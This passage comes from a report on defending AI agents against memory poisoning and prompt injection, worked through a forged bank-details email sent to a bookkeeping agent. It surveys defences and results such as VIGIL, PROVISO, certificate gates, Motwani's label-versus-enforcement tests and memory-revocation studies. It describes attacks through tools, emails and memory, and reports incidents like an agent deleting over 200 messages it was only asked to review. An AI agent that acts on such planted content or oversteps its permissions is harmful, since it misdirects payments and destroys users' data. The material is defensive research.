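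Listing what the agent may do is safer than listing what it may not do, because omissions from the list are easier to notice (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*). If the owner forgets to put a supplier on a list of approved accounts, a legitimate payment fails and someone soon complains. But if a list of blocked accounts leaves out a fraudster, the payment goes through and may never attract attention.

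### Reading the state again before acting

The facts can change between the check and the action. Suppose the agent confirms on Monday that the April invoice is unpaid and schedules a payment for Wednesday. On Tuesday, the owner pays the invoice by hand. Unless the program checks the invoice again on Wednesday, the company will pay the printer twice.

A time-of-check to time-of-use flaw occurs when the state changes between an agent's check and the action that relies on it. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the first study devoted to such flaws in language-model agents was *Mind the Gap* (2025). *Mind the Gap* introduced a set of 66 test tasks and combined three countermeasures. One rewrites the user's request to make the agent confirm the state immediately before acting, another monitors whether the state has changed,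 and the third merges the check and the action into a single tool. Together they lowered the rate of these flaws from 12% to 8%.

A payment program can close the gap between check and payment more reliably by reading the invoice again inside the same database transaction that makes the payment. It can also include a version number in the call, as in "pay if the supplier's record is still version 12", so that the database rejects the payment if anyone has edited the record since the check. Neither method would expose the forgery if the record contains the fraudster's account number, because a second reading would return the same number.

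### Actions that fail without an error

A stale reference does the most harm when the action appears to succeed. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) calls this a silent failure. In a clean failure, by contrast, the action doesn't take effect and the agent learns it has to try again.

To measure silent failures, Althoubi prepared 640 edits to 224 files of Python code and fixed the correct result of each one in advance. The experiment then altered the files by adding or removing lines or changing the indentation, as might happen between the moment an agent reads a file and the moment its edit arrives. The table shows what happened in the altered files, in per cent:

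| How the edit finds its place | Applied correctly | Applied wrongly with no error |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes the old code exactly | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| Quotes the old code, ignoring spacing | 57.1 | 0.0 |
| Quotes the old code, accepting close matches | 97.7 | 2.3 |
| Quotes the lines around the change (a "diff") | 37.5–53.6 | 0.0 |
| Gives line numbers | 0.0 | 99.1 |

All five formats worked every time in unaltered files, so a test using only unaltered files would have found no difference between them. A sixth format, which names the function to replace, changed the wrong function 12.7% of the time even in those files, because some functions shared a name.

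Accepting close matches silently went wrong in 39% of edits that changed several places, even though it looks like the best choice in the table. Althoubi's own program accepts a close match only if it is very similar to the quoted code and clearly better than the next candidate. It made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials, but it completed only 51% of the single-place edits in altered files, compared with 98% for the looser method.

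The same choice exists in bookkeeping. An instruction to change the account number in row 12 of the supplier sheet will change the wrong supplier's number if someone has inserted a row above it. If the instruction instead quotes the supplier's name and old account number, it will fail without changing anything when those details no longer match the sheet.

Althoubi also tested a checker for shell commands, the typed instructions that coding agents give to an operating system. The test set had 9,930 commands for 482 programs, and 1,986 of the commands were valid. The invalid ones named a nonexistent program, had broken syntax or used an option the program doesn't offer. The checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones.

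Every false alarm came from the check on options, which relies on incomplete lists that the checker extracts from each program's help text. The checks on syntax and program names raised no false alarms and caught every syntax and program-name error, which together made up half of the invalid commands. Althoubi suggests letting these exact checks block a command, while the check on options only issues a warning. When the checker ignored one ambiguous type of option, the false positive rate fell to 7.0% and detection stayed the same. However, the test contained no errors of that type, so it couldn't have shown a drop in detection.

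Four-fifths of the test commands were invalid, a much higher share than in normal work. In a small trial with real output from a Claude model, all 42 commands were valid. If an agent writes 10,000 commands and 1% are invalid, a checker with the same detection and false-alarm rates as in the test will catch about 96 of the 100 invalid commands and raise 990 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eleven will be correct.

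Althoubi's checks take milliseconds and need no model, but they assume that the agent may make mistakes and that there is no attacker. They test whether an action can run as written, and the forged payment can, so a checker of this kind would let it through.

### Judging actions with a model: VIGIL and PROVISO

Some questions are hard to write as rules, such as whether a reply to the printer reveals more than it should. Developers often give these to a model judge, a second language model that reads a proposed action and approves or rejects it.

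*VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to check an agent's plans before it carries them out. One model reads only the user's request and derives limits from it. For a trip, it might allow only travel tools and payments to merchants. Another model rewrites the descriptions and results of tools to remove commands and false urgency. The agent then explores several possible courses of action without carrying them out. A verifying model checks each one against the limits and then decides whether the request requires it. If not, the agent goes back and tries another.

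The researchers focused on attacks by the supplier of a tool, who can put instructions in the tool's description or its error messages. They also ran 949 attacks from AgentDojo, which arrive in emails and other data. The table gives the results in per cent, with Qwen3-max as the agent's model first and Gemini 2.5 Pro second:

| Defence | Successful attacks through tools | Successful attacks through data | Tasks completed without an attack |
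|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 / 58.9 | 38.9 / 16.7 | 79.6 / 65.3 |
| CaMeL | 25.3 / 27.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 46.8 / 30.8 |
| VIGIL | 8.1 / 12.0 | 0.3 / 0.2 | 74.5 / 40.8 |

Much of VIGIL's protection came from the verifier. Without it, 45% of the attacks through tools succeeded on Qwen3-max. VIGIL was weakest against tools that were merely advertised as better than the real ones. These attacks succeeded 24% of the time with Qwen3-max and 38% with Gemini. They contain no command to remove, and text filters have the same problem with plain false statements.

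VIGIL would also have little basis for detecting the forged bank details. The request "pay the printer's April invoice" permits a payment to the printer but does not specify which account belongs to the printer. VIGIL's threat model also treats the agent's private memory as trusted, which would include the entry from March.

PROVISO is a learned judge that keeps track of where each piece of text came from. It is a small neural network that runs after the agent has proposed an action and before anything carries it out. It receives the text with marks that separate trusted sources from external ones, and anything the agent wrote after reading external content counts as external too. PROVISO then compares the proposed action with an alternative, which can be a refusal or another way of continuing. Yan and colleagues include the alternative because a refusal has a cost as well, for instance an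 unpaid invoice. When the alternative is a refusal, PROVISO estimates the probability *p* that the action is unsafe and blocks it if

*p* > τ

where τ is a threshold that the developers choose on a separate set of examples.

On AgentDojo, attackers reached their goal in 0.28% of attempts against PROVISO, and the agent still completed 85% of its tasks under attack. Among the competing defences, SecAlign let the agent complete the most tasks, but 3.46% of attacks against it succeeded. On a benchmark of single tool calls, PROVISO missed one unsafe call and blocked five harmless ones. In a payment task where the documents conflicted with the user's authorisation a quarter of the time, fewer than 0.4% of cases ended in an unsafe transfer.

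These results are strong, but PROVISO learns from labelled outcomes and is never given the rule that only the user may choose the recipient, so it can break that rule. Yan and colleagues trained it separately for each benchmark and didn't test attacks designed against it. In the AgentDojo test, the system had to try both courses of action in a copy of the environment, which a company can't do with a real bank transfer. If the printer really has changed banks, an alternative that pays the old account would have the same drawback as MemLineage's repair.

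### Certificates instead of opinions

Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, remove the model from the final decision. They distinguish harmful actions caused by an attacker's instructions from those caused by a false belief that would justify the action if it were true. The forged bank email creates such a belief, but an agent can also form one by misreading a screen, with no attacker involved.

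Their design, evidence-carrying agents, handles an action in four steps:

1. The model proposes an action, such as sending an email.
2. A fixed list states which facts must hold for that action, for example that the recipient is trusted and the user intended the message.
3. Narrow programs read the web page or document directly and issue certificates for the facts they can confirm. A certificate records the value, where it appeared, which program found it and how far to trust its source.
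4. A gate compares the certificates with the list. It allows the action, blocks it or asks for confirmation.

Nothing the model writes counts as a certificate. For the April payment, a program could certify that the email contains the account number, but the certificate would mark the source as untrusted. If the list of requirements for payments includes a trusted recipient, the gate blocks the payment. The study's five lists cover clicking, typing, opening pages, sending messages and extracting data, so the company would have to write its own list for payments.

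Zhang and colleagues divide the remaining risk into parts that a developer can measure. The chance that an unsupported claim turns a refusal into a permission is at most

δ_list + δ_code + Σ ε_p

where δ_list is the chance that the list omits a necessary fact, δ_code is the chance that a software fault bypasses the gate, and ε_p is the chance of a false certificate for each unsupported fact *p*. Suppose these are 2%, 0.1% and 1% for a payment with one unsupported fact. The total risk is then at most 3.1%. If the company forgets to require a trusted recipient, δ_list is 100% and the bound gives no protection at all.

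In 200 tasks with certificates that programs had extracted from the content, none of the 140 unsafe actions passed the gate, and all the legitimate tasks succeeded. When the gate used one program instead of several, 40% of the attacks based on false beliefs got through. Attacks on the programs succeeded 15% of the time at first. After four repairs, none of 1,700 attempts succeeded, but these covered only known kinds of attack. In a separate stress test, 428 of 600 attacks that manipulated a document's hidden structure still fooled the program that reads it. The lists of necessary facts are also hard to complete. When GPT-5.4 wrote them for 12 new tools, it found 46% of the facts, and an expert had to approve the final versions.

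The researchers also tried GPT-5.4 as a judge in place of the gate. It let through 99% of the unsafe actions in 500 tasks. Giving it the list of required facts lowered this to 91%, and several rounds of deliberation lowered it to 79%, but only 71% of legitimate tasks succeeded with that version. These figures are limited evidence about model judges in general, because a judge's performance depends heavily on its instructions and on the attack. In another test, the same model with different instructions stopped all 40 ordinary unsafe actions and let through 7 of 30 that the researchers had designed to mislead it.

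### Errors that agent and judge share

A judge is most useful if it notices what the agent missed. The chance that a bad payment gets past both is

P(agent proposes it) × P(judge approves it, given that the agent proposed it)

The second factor can be much larger than the judge's error rate in a general test, because the bad payments that reach the judge have already fooled a similar model. Shared errors also limit the benefit of adding more judges. Two judges that each miss 10% of bad payments will together let through 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same payments.

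Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was much higher between accurate models, and between pairs that shared a developer or base architecture. A judge from another developer may therefore help, but the benefit could shrink as models improve.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that general language models and models built specially for grading make some of the same errors when used as judges, as do judges from different vendors. Some of these may not be the models' errors, because the human graders may have followed unwritten conventions.

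Many evaluations of judges don't measure what a company needs. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on agents that handle transactions, points out that researchers usually test whether a judge ranks answers as people do, which doesn't show what the judge misses. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tests this more directly by showing the same judge a record of an agent's work and a copy with one planted error. A flag counts only if the error caused it, so a judge can't score well by flagging everything.

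A better model judge would make little difference for the forged email, because it has the same limit as a text filter. A simple program with access to the bank's records would do better than either. A model judge can still add protection if it can hold a payment but can't release one that a rule has refused. Its mistakes can then delay payments but can't override the rule.

### Complete mediation

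These tests cover only the actions that go through them, a limit that *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) describes for controls in general. If the bookkeeping agent can open the bank's website in a browser as well as call the payment tool, a check on the tool covers only one of the two routes. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized.

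Checking an output before it takes effect also matters during start-up and recovery, when programs often take shortcuts. A check on only the model's new output would miss a tool call that runs directly from a saved history, as in the Strands toolkit.

Saltzer and Schroeder also advised caution about storing the result of an earlier check to save time. If someone's authority changes, the system has to update every stored result. VIGIL stores courses of action that its verifier has approved, which limits the work of checking as tasks accumulate. If the bookkeeping company did the same and the April payment had passed, the agent might rely on that approval to pay the May invoice into the fraudster's account.

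## Enforcement, user confirmation and their cost

A rule that blocks payments to unconfirmed accounts will block the printer's genuine new account as well as a fraudster's, so someone at the company has to decide which new accounts to allow. That takes time, and it protects the company only if the person checks each account before approving it. If the agent's model reliably avoided acting on entries labelled untrusted, the company might not need the rule.

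### Warning the model and blocking the action

If a program refuses any payment based on an entry labeled untrusted, the model can't make that payment even if it ignores the label.

An instruction in the context window can also disappear. In February 2026, a system compacted an email agent's context and dropped its owner's instruction to confirm before acting. The agent then deleted more than 200 messages that the owner had only asked it to review. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) cites the case as an example of memory that misstates what an agent may do. A program that held every deletion for approval would have stopped the agent even without the instruction.

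An attacker who can write to the agent's memory can also imitate a mark of authority. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, argues that a model can't tell from an entry's text whether such a mark is genuine. In Leong's tests, a program outside the model rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records before the model saw them. This shows that the checks work as designed, but they don't examine whether a permitted action is sensible, and deletions within the scope of a valid permission still happened in 31 of 42 trials. If the bookkeeping company lets its agent send the printer's payments to any account, the program will allow the fraud even if it enforces that permission perfectly.

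The owner's approval therefore has to be specific. General approval covers a kind of action, such as paying the printer, while confirmation of an exact value, as in Jiang and colleagues' PerMIT, covers one account number. General approval given in February, when the printer was still with its old bank, also covers the April payment to the fraudster, but confirmation of the old account number doesn't. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) adds that the system should check again if any detail of the action changes after the user has reviewed it.

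### Labels and enforcement on six models

In November 2026, *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) compared labels with enforcement on the same work. Each run simulates 60 sessions of a back-office assistant that deals with 20 invented companies. The user states 20 details directly, such as a company's payout account. Another 15 genuine details arrive only in outside documents, such as a supplier's email giving its account number.

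The outside documents also contain 30 planted items. Ten are instructions to copy material to an outside address, ten contradict a value the user has stated, and ten supply a value the user never gave. Between 1 and 40 sessions later, the user makes a request that depends on the same detail. Each model is run five times, for a total of 150 planted items. Every five sessions, the system merges entries on the same topic and keeps the newest value.

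Motwani tested three conditions. The first has no defence, and entries don't record their source. In the second, labels show the model which entries are untrusted, but nothing stops it from acting on them. In the third, a program enforces the labels, much as in Louck's origin-bound authority. The program holds any action that relies on an untrusted value until the user confirms that value, never merges trusted entries with untrusted ones, and ranks a value from the user above any other. The simulated user approves every correct value and one in ten planted ones.

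The table gives the results in per cent. The last column shows how often each model acted on an untrusted entry when it could see the label and had no trusted entry to use instead:

| Model | Planted items stored, no defence | Succeeded, no defence | Succeeded, labels shown | Succeeded, labels enforced | Acted despite the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 93 | 67 | 5 | 99 |
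| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 53 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45 | 41 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 43 | 28 | 15 | 0 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Without a defence, results ranged from 2% to 93%, mostly because the models differed in what they stored. The five models other than Llama stored something from only 34 of 290 bluntly worded planted documents, but several stored most of the plainly worded ones. A keyword filter on new entries changed nothing for any model.

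With the labels, models that could see both trusted and untrusted entries and relied on one of them picked the trusted entry in all 990 cases. Llama and Terra failed when only an untrusted entry was available. Kwon's passive tags had little effect, while Zhan and colleagues' labels stopped most forbidden calls. Motwani's results suggest that much of this difference comes from which model was used, though the labels in those studies were also worded differently.

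With enforcement, the only attacks that succeeded were the ones the simulated user approved. All of them were on Llama, which proposed the planted value every time. Llama's attack success rate was zero when the user never approved a planted value and 15% when the user approved half of them.

For Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku, enforcement lowered the attack success rate by at most about one percentage point compared with labels alone. The program may still be needed with a careful model, because the next version of the model may be less careful, and these attacks were simple and may have been easy to resist.

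### The cost when nobody attacks

Motwani then removed the planted items and ran the same work again, to see what the defence costs on an ordinary day. The table gives the share of requests, in per cent, that the agent completed correctly without involving the user, and what happened to the rest under enforcement:

| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | User confirmed a value | Model asked the user | Detail missing from memory |
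|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 93 | 86 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | 75 | 86 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95 | 82 | 86 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98 | 90 | 86 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100 | 70 | 86 | 0 | 13 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89 | 75 | 86 | 0 | 9 | 5 |

All six models ended at 86% because of how Motwani designed the workload. It contains 105 requests once the attacks are gone, and 15 genuine facts that come from outside. Each of these facts requires one exchange with the user, the first time an action depends on it. After that, the system stores the value as the user's own statement and doesn't ask again. The share of requests that involve the user is therefore

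15 / 105 ≈ 14%

Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku respond to the label by prompting the user for the detail. Llama never does, so the program has to show the user the proposed value and its source. In other cases the detail is missing, either because the model never stored it or because it was in an untrusted entry, which expires after 20 sessions.

How often the user must confirm something depends on the number of different outside facts, so the rate can be much lower or much higher than 14%. Suppose the bookkeeping company makes 720 payments a year and ten suppliers send it new account numbers. Confirming those ten numbers with the owner would affect about 1.4% of payments. But if the company also requires confirmation of each invoice amount, every payment will involve the owner.

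Labels without enforcement hurt the careful models more, even though nothing was blocking them, because of how the system merged entries. Suppose the agent asks the owner for the printer's account number because its only entry comes from an email. The owner types the number in. At the next consolidation, the system merges that answer with the email's entry and gives the merged entry the lower trust level and the earlier expiry date. When the next invoice arrives, the agent sees an untrusted entry and asks the same question again.

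In this condition, 80 of Gemini's 155 exchanges with the user (about 52%) concerned a detail that the user had already supplied. The share was about 42% for Sonnet and Haiku. Zhan and colleagues' rule of giving every memory the least trusted label caused similar damage. Motwani's enforced condition avoids this damage by keeping trusted and untrusted entries apart. Keeping them apart doesn't require a program to block actions, so labels with a better merging rule might hinder careful models no more than enforcement does. Motwani didn't test this combination.

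The attacks in this experiment were fixed texts that nobody adapted to the defence, so the success rates without enforcement are minimum estimates. The enforced rules don't depend on wording, but a cleverer attacker could still try to influence the person who confirms. The tasks were short and synthetic, and each statement carried a marker that let the system find it exactly, whereas real systems search by similarity. The system marked everything the model wrote as untrusted if the model had read an outside document in the same session, so better records could lower the cost.

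The simulated user's behaviour favoured the defence because it always knew the correct value, gave it at once, and never had to change it. The printer's change of bank is a harder case because the owner had already typed in the old account number, which outranks the one in the email under the enforced rules. The agent would be safe from a forged email, but if the email were genuine, it would keep paying the closed account without asking anyone.

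### Lost memories, lost permissions and approvals

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured how four memory defences affect an agent's answers to questions about long conversations, again with no attacker. None had a detectable effect on accuracy, although the test could have missed a change of two or three percentage points. Using all four together increased the number of tokens by 4.5%.

The accuracy figure does not capture every mistake. One defence had a language model examine each retrieved memory and drop any it judged untrustworthy. It dropped only 2.2% of the memories it examined, but 14.9% of the questions lost at least one. In an audit of 50 dropped memories, only two gave any reason to distrust them. Another 26 were relevant to the question, and in three of those cases the agent's answer changed from right to wrong. Losing a memory could matter more in bookkeeping, for instance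 if it held the owner's instruction to withhold payment until the print shop corrected an invoice.

The overhead of provenance checks can't be determined from Bhowmik's study. Its provenance check never blocked anything, because the test conversations carried no record of origin and the system treated every message as the user's. The study also doesn't measure the overhead of user confirmations, because none of its four defences acted when the agent called a tool.

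Cerruti and colleagues found a much larger cost when they filtered stored permissions by source. In their tests, one model kept a record of who may do what in an organisation as people granted, changed and withdrew permissions. A second model then acted on that record alone. The tests involved no attacker, but the first model made mistakes. When the record wrongly permitted an action, the second model carried it out in 99% of trials.

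The filter keeps a permission only if every source it cites is someone entitled to grant it. It reduced the share of unauthorised requests that the agent carried out from 23.5% to 7.3%, but the share of legitimate requests it carried out also fell, from 93.1% to 53.2%, and to 28% in the finance tasks. The filter deleted many valid permissions because they also cited a colleague without that authority. It also kept some wrong ones, because the right person had granted them but their scope was wrong or that person had since withdrawn them.

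Rebuilding the record from the full history after every three updates worked better on both counts. On average, the agent carried out 4.3% of unauthorised requests and 96.0% of legitimate ones. However, the model that kept the record had to read up to three times as much text, and the benefit faded as further updates introduced new mistakes. In one small procurement test, the agent carried out 2.5% of unauthorised requests when the last rebuild came after the misleading messages, and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. This is a reason for the bookkeeping company to keep confirmed account numbers in a list that a program maintains, where the agent can't reword them.

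Kolluri and colleagues count cost as the number of times a person has to approve something. For each completed task, they count the tool calls that the policy wouldn't allow without approval, and then add up the counts:

approval load = Σ (calls that need approval), over all completed tasks

The FIDES paper assumes that an ordinary agent needs approval for every consequential action. On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, this agent had an approval load of 48.2. Adding trust labels and policies reduced the load to 32.4, because the agent asked only when an action depended on untrusted content. FIDES, which also hides untrusted text from the planning model, reduced it to 18.8. The ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks without any approval, about half the rate of FIDES.

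These figures affect how to interpret the earlier comparisons of completed tasks. An undefended agent looks more useful than FIDES if it can act without asking during the test. But if the company would require approval for the agent's payments anyway, FIDES saves work.

Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a whole document. If a trusted client's email contains ten tasks, the owner can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. But that approval covers everything in the document, so if the owner endorses the printer's email because it looks genuine, the system will also trust the new account number. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the person reviews each request properly, and they point out that frequent interruptions make this less likely.

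### Whether people check what they approve

Browser warnings give some grounds for optimism, because people don't ignore all of them. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings shown to users of Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past 7% of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and 23% of Chrome's. For warnings about a site's security certificate, the rates were 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. The type and design of a warning therefore make a large difference to whether people heed it.

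Malware warnings were nearly always correct, while certificate warnings were often caused by harmless sites that were badly configured. Firefox also remembered exceptions, so its users didn't have to dismiss the same certificate warning repeatedly. Akhawe and Felt suspect that repeated warnings made Chrome users less attentive, but they couldn't separate this effect from other differences between the browsers. A request to confirm new bank details is more like a certificate warning, because most such changes will be genuine.

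AI agents can ask for approval dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue when people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless.

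A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also used the results to promote an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

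The simulated user in Motwani's main test approved 10% of planted values, whereas these testers approved 86% of dangerous commands. The enforced rules would still limit the damage from an owner that careless. The program rejects planted instructions and ranks the user's own values first, so only the planted items that fill a gap in those values, a third of the total, should reach the owner for confirmation. Even an owner who approved everything should therefore let through no more than about a third of planted items, compared with the 93% that succeeded on Llama without a defence.

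Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising an agent weakens the skills needed to supervise it. The person approves so many routine steps that approval becomes a habit. They also get less practice at the work the agent now does, so they become worse at recognising mistakes. If developers then train the agent on these approvals, it may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve rather than correct ones.

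Much of the evidence for this argument comes from older kinds of automation and from self-reports. The drop from 17% to 5% supports the argument's first step but is not evidence about lost skills or training. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions in several steps that the person has to keep up with. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports some signs of adaptation, with experienced users approving more actions automatically but also interrupting the agent more often when something looks unusual. That may work for a programmer who is watching the agent, but an owner who is away when the April payment goes out cannot interrupt it.

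### Fewer prompts and better prompts

The obvious remedy is to ask users less often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had switched to automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. A company owner who is asked about ten new accounts a year has much less reason to turn on automatic approval.

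But fewer prompts may not be enough, because Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested standing rules on 113 people without a software background. They supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some approved each action separately. Others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

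The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of excessive actions that participants blocked was 20 percentage points lower with rules. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent asked. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the rules, participants had approved 133 when prompted. Having fewer prompts didn't make participants answer them well, but it may not have caused the extra approvals either, because the groups' designs differed in several ways.

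What the prompt shows also matters. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a harmless-looking file that it has built from the full invoices. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved (%) | Safe requests approved (%) | Median time (seconds) |
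|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0 | 91.7 | 16.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3 | 90.0 | 23.4 |
| The same, with the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5 | 87.5 | 38.6 |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to its sources | 24.2 | 85.8 | 33.2 |

Volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompt gave more information, but they took longer and refused a few safe requests. The effect of the last step, linking the facts, is uncertain. After adjustment, it lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Even with the best prompt, the volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

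*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which uses interviews and survey-style evidence to study how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests showing users whether an action can be undone. It also describes a person who refused several requests, then saw the agent try another approach and didn't know whether it still respected the refusal. A company can avoid this uncertainty by having the payment program record a refused account number and reject it whichever route the agent tries.

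Mitchell and colleagues propose measuring the reviewer as well. A company can occasionally plant a known error and see whether the reviewer catches it. At the bookkeeping company, an accountant could send a fake change of bank details and see whether the owner approves it. Such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, but they would show whether asking the owner to confirm changes catches errors.

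### Confirmation through a second channel

An attentive owner can still approve the forged account, because the number in the prompt will match the one in the March email. Motwani points out that if the agent asks the user for a value, the user may copy the planted one from the same email. The agent would then store the fraudster's number as a fully trusted statement from the owner.

Phoning the printer on the number already on file avoids this, but only if the owner really makes the call. The chance that a forged account passes this check is roughly

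P(owner skips the call) + P(owner calls) × P(the call wrongly confirms the account)

If the owner skips one call in ten, and one in a hundred of the calls made gives the wrong answer, the total failure rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 11%. Nearly all of these failures come from skipped calls, so the company gains most by making the call hard to skip.

One way to do this follows from another of Mitchell and colleagues' suggestions, that people record their own view before they see the agent's. The payment program could hide the emailed number, ask the owner to type in the number the printer gives over the phone, and release the payment only if the two match. An owner in a hurry could still copy the number from the email, but a colleague without access to the accounts mailbox couldn't. Neither Motwani nor Hossain and colleagues tested a phone call, so its real error rate in this setting is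 unknown. With ten new accounts a year, the company would need to make ten calls.

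## Withdrawing bad content from a store

Suppose nobody phoned the printer before the April payment. In May, the printer calls to ask about its unpaid invoice, and the company learns that the new account belongs to a fraudster. By then, the agent has stored the account number in four entries: a note about the March email, a record of the April payment, a summary of the printer that also contains payment terms set by the owner, and a step in a procedure for paying the printer.

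The company can withdraw the number in four ways:

| Operation | What it does | Forged details left in the store | Harmless content lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Removes one entry, here the March note | The payment record, the summary and the procedure | None |
| Revocation | Keeps the note but bars it from supporting a payment | The note, and three copies that may still have authority | None |
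| Retraction | Removes everything derived from the email | Any copy without a recorded link to the email | The payment terms, the other steps of the procedure and the record of where the April money went |
| Rollback | Restores the store as it was before the email | None | Everything true that the agent has stored since early March |

All four leave the email itself in the accounts mailbox, where the agent could find it and store the number again. Lin and colleagues treat preventing this and deleting the stored record as separate tasks.

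### Deleted entries and their copies

Deleting an entry can fail to remove even that entry's own text. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) reports that version 2.2.1 of Mem0 writes the text of a deleted memory into a history table. Databases also tend to keep deleted rows in their files until something overwrites them. These leftovers matter most when they contain secrets, because someone who steals the files can read them. They are less of a danger to the May payment, because the agent doesn't normally search them, though it does search the copies it wrote itself.

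Ameur and colleagues tested how common such copies are by adding 71 invented secrets, such as door codes, to ten long conversations. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters wrote memories of each session, and the researchers then deleted the messages that contained the secrets. In 60 of the 71 cases, another memory still contained the exact secret.

### Revoked entries that still reach the agent

Many memory systems mark an outdated entry as invalid instead of deleting it, so that people can still look up what the store contained earlier. The mark prevents an agent from using the entry only if the system checks it at retrieval. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested this in September 2026 on five memory systems: Graphiti, Zep, Mem0, LangMem and cognee.

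The researchers gave each system an old policy that permitted something harmful and a newer one that forbade it. They revoked the old policy in two ways. In the direct test, they wrote it with the system's own mark for an invalid entry. In the indirect test, they gave the system plain text about the change, and it had to detect the revocation itself. Zep took part only in the indirect test because its interface doesn't allow writing an entry with such a mark. An agent then queried the store with an ordinary question and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. The tests covered nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials for each pair of scenario and model.

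After a policy was directly revoked, Graphiti still returned it for all 81 pairs of scenario and model, and ranked it above its replacement. Mem0 did the same when the researchers switched off a filter that is on by default. Agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of the 1,620 trials on these two systems. Filtering out revoked entries before the agent saw them reduced this rate to zero, while an instruction to disregard superseded facts reduced it only to 37.2%, because nothing in the retrieved text showed which policy was the old one.

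Shen and colleagues' conclusion that no system enforces revocation by default is too strong for the direct test, where Mem0's default settings withheld the revoked policy and LangMem and cognee kept no copy of it. The conclusion fits the indirect test better. Graphiti recorded the revocation in four of nine scenarios and Zep in six, but Zep doesn't show this mark to the application, which therefore can't filter by it. The other three systems never recorded the revocation. So if the owner only tells the agent that the March email was a forgery, the store may keep the fraudster's number as a valid entry.

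The 43.1% average covers very different cases. Agents took the unsafe action in 81% of trials when the system prompt had no rule against it, and in 13% when it did. In the scenario closest to bookkeeping, a money transfer above the permitted limit, the rate was 4%. The scenarios with and without a rule differed in other ways too, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the rule.

Revoking the March note also leaves the agent's record of the April payment in force. In another test on Graphiti, Shen and colleagues saved the agent's unsafe decision as an ordinary entry and then filtered out the revoked policy. Later agents still took the unsafe action in 72% to 83% of runs. When decisions went through Graphiti's normal process for new text, only 6% stayed in the store as valid entries, and later agents took the unsafe action in 8% to 13% of runs. A second agent that reads the same store isn't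 much of a safeguard. With no filter, a reviewing agent chose the unsafe action in 96% of the runs in which the first agent had done so.

The researchers also built a guard that withholds the older of two retrieved entries that conflict. It stopped some unsafe actions where the system had recorded no revocation, but it also withheld some current policies. With the forged bank details, it would withhold the printer's real number because the fraudster's is newer.

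### Retracting a source

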